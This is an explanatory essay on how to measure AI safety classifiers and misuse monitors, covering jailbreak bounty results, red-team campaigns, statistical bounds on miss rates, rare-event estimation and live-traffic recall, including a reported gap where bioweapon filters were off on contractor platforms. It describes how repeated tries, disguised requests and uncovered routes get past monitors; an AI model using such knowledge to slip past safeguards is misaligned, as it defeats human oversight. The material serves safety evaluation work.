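In the bounty for the two-stage system, nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name these experts or say how many hours the work took, and they report no similar attempt on the final system.

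Differences in tester skill matter more for interpreting the bounty than any of the intervals. A Poisson interval accounts only for chance in the results of testers like those who took part. If only 1 person in 500 had the skill to find a universal jailbreak, a bounty with 183 active testers, the number in the 2025 program, would have a 69% chance of including no such person. More hours of testing by the same people would then hardly help.

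Similarly, the 2025 study of the first-generation classifiers counted no universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic later wrote that a bounty program on those classifiers had produced one, presumably in a later round.

Anthropic could reply that the classifiers exist mainly to stop novices, and that they are doing their job if experts need substantial effort and special tools to get past them. This is reasonable for an attacker who works alone, but a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has published. Anthropic now runs a continuing bounty program, partly to give people a legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

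Red-teaming results depend on the testers' pay as well as their skill. Sharma and colleagues point out that their testers earned the full reward once their answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had no reason to go further. A bounty of $35,000 may attract a good freelancer for a few weeks, but the results provide little evidence of what a government laboratory could do with a year and a salaried team.

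### How OpenAI tests its biology monitors

OpenAI combines a fixed test with attacks by outsiders. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports 94.8% recall on the fixed test, a set of difficult biology cases. Biology experts and company staff checked the cases, so the test gives a miss rate on known harmful content, which a bounty can't provide.

The card doesn't include the number of cases. With 100 cases, a recall of 95% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%, and with 1,000 the interval would be about 93.5% to 96.3%. The results table also omits the false-positive rate, so a reader can't tell how much of the recall comes from a low threshold.

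A miss rate of 5.2% matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 66% of the time. OpenAI says it is less worried about a single reply getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps and expects frequent refusals and bans to get in the way. Recall on individual cases doesn't measure whether that is true.

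Red-teamers come closer to testing it. Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3. They could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, so they had far more help than Anthropic's bounty testers. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found, how many queries they sent or how many concerned biology, so outsiders can't calculate a discovery rate to compare with Anthropic's.

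OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private teams found no jailbreak for the newer model that met its criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task. This is encouraging, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the teams made. When Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreaks, they at least reported that about 183 people had spent some 4,700 hours looking.

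OpenAI combined the two approaches for GPT-5.6. It created six tasks that stand in for work on new biological threats and had red-teamers attempt them. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts, close to the 94.8% on the labelled set, which suggests that the labelled set is not much easier than what red-teamers write. OpenAI describes the result as early, and the figure depends on who decided which prompts were key.

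Stored attacks are a poorer substitute for live testers because they favour systems the attackers did not practise on. The GPT-6 Astra card gives an extreme example from a test of the models without their classifiers, in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of one set of attacks concerning severe biological harm and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. But OpenAI had instructed the attacking programs to break earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more credible but doesn't make the comparison fair.

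Outside testers can also switch off one layer to see what the others do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, which the organisation received on October 26, three weeks before release. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. With all the production safeguards on, the system had refused these requests from the start. A test of the complete system would therefore have given a perfect score both before and after the repair, and would not have shown that the early version depended almost entirely on its classifiers.

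## How many clean tests does it take to rule out a rare miss?

The four teams that found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra had a clean result, meaning a test with no misses. A clean result limits how high a classifier's miss rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The limit depends on the number of independent tests.

### The rule of three

If a classifier misses a share *p* of harmful prompts, the chance that it catches *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

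(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to doctors at a time when some surgeons were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. It works well when *n* is above 30.

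If a classifier catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test, and the prompts are independent, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, testers need 3,000 prompts with no misses.

The Clopper–Pearson method extends this to tests that do find misses. If the classifier misses *k* of *n* prompts, the upper limit is the *p* at which *k* misses or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

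Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of *n*. When *k* is zero, only (1 − p)^n remains on the left, so the rule of three approximates this method. Scholz (2007) derives the general case in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*. With 300 prompts, one miss raises the limit from 0.99% to 1.57%, and two misses raise it to 2.08%.

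The upper limit is not an estimate of the miss rate. If one classifier misses nothing in 300 prompts and another misses nothing in 3,000, their limits are 1% and 0.1%, but this is no evidence that the second is ten times better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations to be cautious can lead to worse decisions.

### An attacker with 300 tries

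The same equation gives an attacker's chance of success. At a miss rate of 1%, the probability that at least one of 300 independent tries gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. So testers who make 300 attempts can rule out only miss rates at which an attacker with as many tries would almost certainly succeed.

To keep that attacker's chance of success at 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.017%, and testers would need about 17,500 clean tests to show that it is that low. In general, they need about 58 clean tests for each try the attacker gets. The average miss rate is a reasonable measure when many people each ask once, but not when one person keeps asking.

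Real tries are rarely independent, because some questions are much easier to get past the classifier than others. If one weapons question in ten gets past on 10% of tries and the other nine never do, the average miss rate is still 1%. But someone who needs the answer to one particular question has only about a 10% chance of getting it, even after 300 tries.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this variation to predict how often attacks on chatbots would succeed with more tries. The researchers made 100 attempts on each harmful question, fitted a curve to the differences between questions, and predicted the share of questions on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.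 One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one try per question would have ranked the two wrongly. The method assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a clean result as evidence for choosing between two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an unacceptable harm rate, which is the share of test prompts that lead to a harmful output. Under the other, the rate is half as high and acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

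likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unacceptable by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 items. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for a clean result on all 520 prompts is 0.07, which lowers the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 7%. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

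Kaur solves the formula for the number of independent prompts needed to support each strength of claim, provided that none of them produces a miss.

| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worse rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
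| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three again. Which row an operator needs depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the odds that the system is unsafe start out even, those odds have to fall to 1 to 100 before approval is justified.

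The table also implies that this kind of testing stops being informative below a certain rate. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds when the rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for any category of weapons with a rate below this, but doesn't claim that any such category exists.

This also applies to a classifier tested only on harmful prompts, with "miss rate" in place of "harm rate". A test of a whole chatbot, however, also counts prompts that would have failed without the classifier. In a sample from the 2025 bounty, only 16% of prompts could have worked on an unguarded model. At that rate, only 48 of 300 clean prompts would have tested the classifier, so the upper limit would be 1% for the harm rate but about 6% for the miss rate.

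Operators' measured miss rates are far above Kaur's line. OpenAI's biology checks for GPT-5.6 missed about 5% of a set of difficult cases, so a few hundred similar prompts would almost certainly produce some misses, and testers could measure the rate directly. The line matters when an operator wants to claim a miss rate low enough to stop someone who can try thousands of times.

### What counts as one test

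All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. By Kaur's definition, an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start again, knowing nothing of the first attempt.

If ten experts each send 100 probes and none gets through, counting each probe as a trial gives 1,000 trials and an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. Counting each expert's campaign as a trial gives only ten, and the chance that the next such expert succeeds could be as high as 26%. Most readers of a safety report probably want the second number. Longer campaigns don't add trials, but they are still worthwhile because they make each trial more likely to find a weakness that exists.

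By the same rule, the 183 active testers in the 2025 bounty count as 183 trials at most. Since none of them found a universal jailbreak, the chance that a similar tester would find one under the same conditions is at most about 1.6%.

Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. Survey statisticians correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 300 prompts consist of 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 prompts then carry as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. With 12 ideas worded 25 ways each and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4 and the equivalent number of independent prompts falls to about 88.

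Kaur describes this correction as an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate differ from group to group. For the 30 ideas, that model gives a limit of about 1.4%. Both methods require testers to know the correlation, which published reports hardly ever include.

Published reports can also leave unclear what counts as one trial. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate only per prompt, although users receive individual responses.

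### Can the test find a weak system?

If a classifier catches all 300 prompts in a test, the prompts may simply be too easy. Testers can check this by running the same prompts on a classifier they know is weak. If the weak classifier also catches all 300, the clean result is almost no evidence that the first classifier rarely misses harmful prompts. Scientists call this kind of check a positive control.

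Red-team campaigns need one too. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a campaign succeeds against a weak system and against an acceptable one. In the examples below, the odds that the system is weak start at 1 to 1. The probabilities in the third row are invented, and the others are Kaur's illustrations.

| Success against a weak system | Success against an acceptable system | Odds after one failed campaign | Odds after three |
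|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 to 1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.96 to 1 | 0.88 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

One failed campaign of the first kind is stronger evidence than three of the second. A procedure that breaks nearly every system, or almost none, does little to separate good systems from bad ones. Testers therefore need to know how often a procedure breaks acceptable systems as well as weak ones. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to measure because testers need a system they already know to be acceptable.

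The control also has to be hard enough to show whether testers would notice a classifier with one serious gap. Anthropic's automated test in 2025 succeeded on 86% of prompts when Claude had no classifiers, which shows that the prompts could work, but not whether testers would notice such a gap. A better control would be a classifier from which the developer has deliberately removed one topic. The four teams' clean result on GPT-6 Astra would be more convincing if OpenAI had reported how often such teams break a system with a known weakness in the same amount of time.

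### Weak points in Kaur's argument

The mathematics is simple enough to check with a calculator, and Kaur does not claim it is new. The assumptions are more doubtful, because the rates at the top of the table are hypothetical and nobody has measured the true rates for the most severe harms.

Clean results also look weaker because the two hypotheses, miss rates of 1% and 0.5%, are hard to tell apart. If the alternative to 1% were a classifier that never misses, testers would need 230 clean prompts instead of 458 to cut the odds of the 1% rate to a tenth. The ceiling of 100,000 trials also depends on budget. Testers sent 695,000 queries to one of Anthropic's systems, although far fewer were independent.

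Even with unlimited prompts, a clean result would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary chats, and nobody knows how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' prompts, because no large public collection of such prompts exists.

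The biggest uncertainty is adaptive search, which Kaur regards as the most important open question about the result. The table assumes that testers hit a weakness at a fixed rate, as if they drew prompts at random. A tester who learns from each failure might find a flaw that affects 1 prompt in 100,000 after a few hundred attempts. Kaur says that demonstrating this would move the boundary.

### Estimating misses that nobody has seen

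Plain counting needs so many tests because almost none of them turn up a miss. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for that. If testers send a dangerous kind of prompt 1,000 times as often as users would, each miss on it counts as a thousandth of a miss.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started the current work on such estimates for language models. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one to four layers and tried to estimate how often random input would make a model choose a particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. A second approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal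 activations without finding an input that produces the token, did worse but beat plain counting.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because it never sampled one. The activation method tended to overestimate their probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into likelier steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the activation method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage. The tests covered only tiny models and single tokens.

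*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from five open chatbots, sampling from a deliberately less safe version of each model and correcting for the difference. This matched the results of plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

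None of these studies estimated a classifier's miss rate. The method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful. An operator has the weights for its own classifier, but outside testers usually don't. To estimate misses across many different prompts, an operator would also need to know how often real attackers use each kind of prompt, or the correction would be wrong.

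Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses instead. They calculate each test query's probability of drawing a harmful answer, even if it hasn't drawn one yet, and track how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Under a common pattern in extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

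Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the negative natural logarithm of the highest chance has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor for each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 3.9, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have about a 1 in 50 chance.

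Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a standard alternative method were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold.

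The subjects were chatbots, but a similar approach might work for classifiers. If the lowest score is 0.9 among 100 harmful prompts and 0.6 among 1,000, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 catches every prompt in both sets but will probably miss some in a larger set. Developers could publish these lowest scores with almost no extra work.

### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every harmful input, including those that no tester has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted this for three classifiers that they had trained to detect toxic language. They drew a box around the activations that a classifier computes, just before its final step, for 10,000 known toxic texts. The final step, as in a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a score with the logistic function, so the lowest score in the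 box is at a corner that is easy to find.

For example, a classifier might use two activations with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, and the box might run from 1 to 3 for the first activation and from 0 to 4 for the second. The score is lowest at the corner where the first is 1 and the second is 4. The sum there is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. If 0.12 were above the threshold, the classifier would provably flag everything in the box.

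None of the three classifiers passed, even when the researchers replaced the single box with several smaller ones. Some of the known toxic texts scored as low as 0.002, well below the thresholds, so a box drawn around all of them was bound to fail. Plain counting would have found those misses too. A box can also contain points that no real text produces, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the classifier has a real gap.

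The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same activations, and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The figures were 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT, an older language model. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but also raised the number of false alarms on the 100 harmless texts in a separate test set from 6 to 59. These percentages depend on how well the distributions fit the activations. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the same test set, so its 80% may partly reflect a poor fit.

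Any such proof covers only the region of activations that the researchers marked as harmful, based on texts they already had. A new kind of weapons request could produce activations outside that region, and the proof would not cover it.

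## How can misses be counted in live traffic when nobody knows what was missed?

Neither a proof about known texts nor a test with invented prompts shows how many harmful requests got past the classifier last month. The operator may still have those requests in its logs, but reviewers normally read only the conversations that the classifier flagged.

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations, and reviewers find that 95 of the 10,000 are harmful.

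| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | ? |
| Harmless | 9,905 | ? |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |

The precision is 0.95%, but the recall depends on the number shown as a question mark in the top row. If the reviewers calculate recall from the conversations they have read, they get 95 out of 95, or 100%. They would get 100% for any classifier that flagged at least one real case, however many it missed. Statisticians call this verification bias. Medical researchers get the same distortion when doctors biopsy only patients whose screening test was positive.

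For some harms, user reports reveal part of what the classifier missed. Someone who receives a threat may report it, but nobody is likely to report a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent, because the only person who read it wanted the answer.

### Labelling a random sample of what passed

Reviewers can also label a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they label 50,000 and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations at 3 in 50,000, or about 600 of the 9.99 million unflagged conversations. Recall is the 95 harmful conversations caught divided by the sum of those 95 and the number missed, so it could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

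The range is so wide because a sample of 1 conversation in 200 usually contains none of the misses. If the classifier missed only five, the sample has a 97.5% chance of containing none of them. If it missed 100, which would make its recall 49%, the chance is still 61%.

To show that recall is at least 90%, the reviewers would have to rule out 11 or more misses. They would need to find no misses in a sample of about 2.4 million conversations, nearly a quarter of the traffic, which would take 40,000 hours at one minute per conversation. Even if the traffic contained only five misses, a sample that large would probably include at least one, and the reviewers would then have to label still more conversations.

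### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A classifier's scores can help reviewers decide where to look for misses. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the conversations into groups and label a larger share of the conversations in groups where they expect more harm. Here they use the same 50,000 labels, but mostly on conversations that scored just below the threshold.

| Unflagged conversations | Number | Labelled | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
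|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 30,000 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| All lower scores | 9,900,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,480 |

The reviewers labelled one in three of the conversations near the threshold, so each harmful one they found there stands for three. In general, if a group has *N* conversations and the reviewers find *k* harmful ones among the *n* they label,

estimated misses = sum over all groups of N × k/n

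The plain random sample would have included only about 450 conversations from near the threshold, so the upper limit on misses there would have been about 600. The new limit is 19. But the reviewers labelled fewer low-scoring conversations, so the limit for those rises from about 600 to 1,480, and recall could now be as low as 6%.

This is a good tradeoff if most misses score just below the threshold, as they should when people write openly. A request that disguises a weapons project as routine research is more likely to get a low score, and the sample puts almost no upper limit on how many of those misses there could be.

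Importance sampling can do the same without groups by giving each conversation its own chance of selection, usually based on its score. The estimate is right on average if every conversation has a known chance above zero and the reviewers label correctly. However, one label can change the estimate sharply. If the reviewers in the table had found one harmful conversation among the low scores, it would have counted as 495 misses, and the estimated recall would have fallen from 94% to 16%.

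*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that applies this idea to a social platform every day. It samples views, favouring content that looks risky or that many people see. A language model labels the sampled items according to a written policy, and the operator checks the model against a gold set of items with trusted labels. The system then estimates, with a confidence interval, the share of views that went to forbidden content.

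### Prevalence on social networks

Meta has published estimates of this kind for years. In 2019, the company, then called Facebook, argued that prevalence was the right measure because it includes content that nobody detected or reported. It said that in some cases such misses were a bigger reason than slow removal for people seeing harmful content (Facebook, 2019).

The company had also promoted its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) put this rate at over 97% for hate speech but conceded that it doesn't measure what the company missed. For example, a platform might remove 1,000 hateful posts, 970 of which its software found first, and leave up 9,000 that nobody reported. Its proactive rate would be 97%, even though its software found only 9.7% of the hateful posts.

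To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views on Facebook or Instagram, and reviewers label the whole post even if the viewer saw only part of it. For some types of violation, it uses stratified sampling to draw more views from contexts where violations are more likely. Meta doesn't sample every part of both platforms for every type of violation, so an estimate can leave out places where the harm occurs.

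Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the company's first estimate of the share of views that contained hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11%. If that range is a 95% confidence interval, a simple random sample would have needed about 1.6 million labelled views. Estimating a harm found in 1 view in 100,000 with the same relative precision would take about 170 million. This is why labelling a random sample of views works for hate speech but not for weapons of mass destruction.

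*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only two other companies that published prevalence, YouTube and Snap. YouTube's measure, the violative view rate, is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, puts enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram and describes prevalence as consistent. Readers can't calculate a miss rate from this information. Prevalence counts views, so a post viewed a million times counts a million times as much as a post viewed once. If Facebook showed hateful posts to fewer people, prevalence would fall even if the classifier missed as many posts as before.

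The next figures may be harder to compare with these. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI will help measure prevalence in future reports. If the new labeller is stricter or more lenient than the old one, measured prevalence will change even if the content doesn't. If the AI that labels the sample resembles the AI that removes content, both may overlook the same posts, and the estimate will be too low.

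### Labelling errors can outnumber the real cases

Having a language model label all 10 million conversations would avoid sampling, but the low base rate would still distort the count. If 100 conversations are harmful and the model has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and at most 100 harmful ones, making harm look about 100 times as common as it is.

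Human reviewers with the same error rate would wrongly mark about 50 of the 50,000 conversations in the random sample as harmful. Scaled up to all unflagged traffic, those errors would produce almost 10,000 apparent misses and an estimated recall of less than 1%, even if the classifier had really missed only five.

In principle, the operator can correct for this. If the labeller has a recall of *r* and a false-positive rate of *f*, then

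prevalence = (share labelled harmful − f) / (r − f)

This works only if the operator knows *f* very precisely for the traffic in question. If the operator tests the labeller on 100,000 conversations known to be harmless and it gets 100 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. That uncertainty, about 0.02 percentage points either way, is about 20 times the true prevalence of 0.001%. After the correction, the number of harmful conversations could be anything from zero to about 2,000.

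It is more effective to have a second person check every conversation that the first labeller marked. If the second person also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless conversations, and the two people's errors are independent, only about 10 false cases remain in 10 million. In practice more will remain, because ambiguous conversations tend to mislead both people. Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes in both directions when it measures precision. It may have two people review a sample and a third settle disagreements.

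Rechecking the marked conversations won't find harmful ones the first labeller overlooked. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful conversations, the upper limit from the clean random sample rises from about 600 to 750.

### Suicide and psychosis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT conversations contain possible signs of a mental health crisis. Labelling error matters for these estimates, which are the best-known of this kind from an AI company.

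| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The suicide figures for users and messages use different definitions. A user counts only if a conversation includes explicit signs of planning or intent, but a message also counts if it contains implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers, and that its estimates might change materially. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 ordinary message in 10,000, those errors would account for the entire 0.01% for psychosis and mania and a fifth of the 0.05% for suicide. Missed cases lower the estimates. OpenAI didn't give the detector's precision or recall, so readers can't tell whether the figures are too high or too low.

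OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut undesired responses to suicidal users by 65%. If the detector misses people who only hint at their distress, and ChatGPT handles their conversations worse than others, the estimate leaves out the cases that most need fixing.

OpenAI has since described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These can show whether ChatGPT responds well, but not how often real users are in danger, so they don't replace the 2025 estimates.

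### Correcting a model with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's labels for all the traffic with human labels for a random sample. The operator first calculates the share of all conversations that the model labels harmful. It then compares the human and model labels in the sample to estimate the model's average error, and corrects the total:

estimated prevalence = share the model labels harmful + (human share − model share, both in the sample)

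In the example, the model labels 10,100 of the 10 million conversations harmful, or 0.101%. Humans check a random 50,000 and find them all harmless, including 50 that the model had labeled harmful. The correction is therefore −0.1%, which leaves 0.001%, or 100 conversations, and this happens to be the right answer.

Chance could easily have produced a different estimate. With 40 wrong marks in the sample instead of 50, the estimate would be 2,100 harmful conversations, and with 60 it would be minus 1,900. The same 50,000 human labels alone gave an upper limit of about 600. In this simple form, the method improves on human labels alone only when the model's errors are rarer than the harm. It could help with hate speech at 1 view in 1,000, but probably not with bioweapons.

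The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the sample comes from the same traffic as the total. If people label only January's conversations and the model's errors change in February, the correction for February will be wrong.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. Operators can do the same with two detectors. If the first finds *a* harmful conversations, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then

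estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose the classifier flags 95 harmful conversations and a second detector finds 80, of which the classifier had flagged 76. The estimated total is 95 × 80 / 76, or 100, so the classifier's recall would be 95%. This takes far less labelling than a random sample, because reviewers only have to check what the detectors flag.

The calculation assumes that the detectors err independently and that all harmful conversations are equally easy to find. If another 100 harmful conversations are too well disguised for either detector to find, the estimate is still 100 when the true total is 200.

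The formula can badly undercount misses. OpenAI tested its biology checks for GPT-5.6 on a labelled set, where the total number of harmful cases is known. For every 100 harmful cases, the prompt check caught 87.7 and the reply check caught 89.7. Apparently 94.8 were caught by at least one check, which would mean that 82.6 were caught by both. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of 87.7 × 89.7 / 82.6, or 95.2 cases, which implies that the two checks together missed 0.4. They actually missed 5.2, about twelve times as many.

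*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic recently added to its live traffic. After each reply, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm it is and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

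On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both miss doesn't lower the 78%, and one that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Each discovery raises the minimum number of past misses but doesn't set a maximum.

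The count also depends heavily on the unit. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. If the older detectors had overlooked that customer, they would have made more than 100,000 misses counted by violation, but one counted by customer. A random sample of conversations would probably include such a heavy user long before it included someone who asked one dangerous question.

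### Planting known cases

Operators can also create harmful conversations and send them through the live system from test accounts. They know how many they planted, so they can calculate recall directly. If the system catches 285 of 300, its recall on planted cases is 95%, with a confidence interval of roughly 92% to 97%. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

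Unlike a test of the classifier alone, planting cases in live traffic tests the whole chain, including whether a flag reaches a reviewer and whether the reviewer recognises the harm. For a fair test, the operator has to hide which cases are planted from the people being tested, but it also has to stop a planted case before anyone reports it to the police. It must also leave planted cases out of its usage statistics, because adding 300 of them to traffic with 100 real cases would quadruple the apparent prevalence.

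The result applies to real users only if the planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones. For child sexual abuse images, the law usually prohibits planting real examples.

### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

Recall measured on screened traffic leaves out any traffic that bypasses the classifier. For the whole service,

overall recall = share of harmful traffic that reaches the classifier × recall on that traffic

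A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests on the routes it covers catches only 85.5% overall if a tenth of them arrive by a route it doesn't cover. Someone who knows about such a route will use it every time.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the gap, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts the details. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, often without checks good enough to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

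The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic's monitoring therefore had no record of flags from these platforms. A planted test prompt from a contractor's account would have exposed the problem on the first day.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent in that period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

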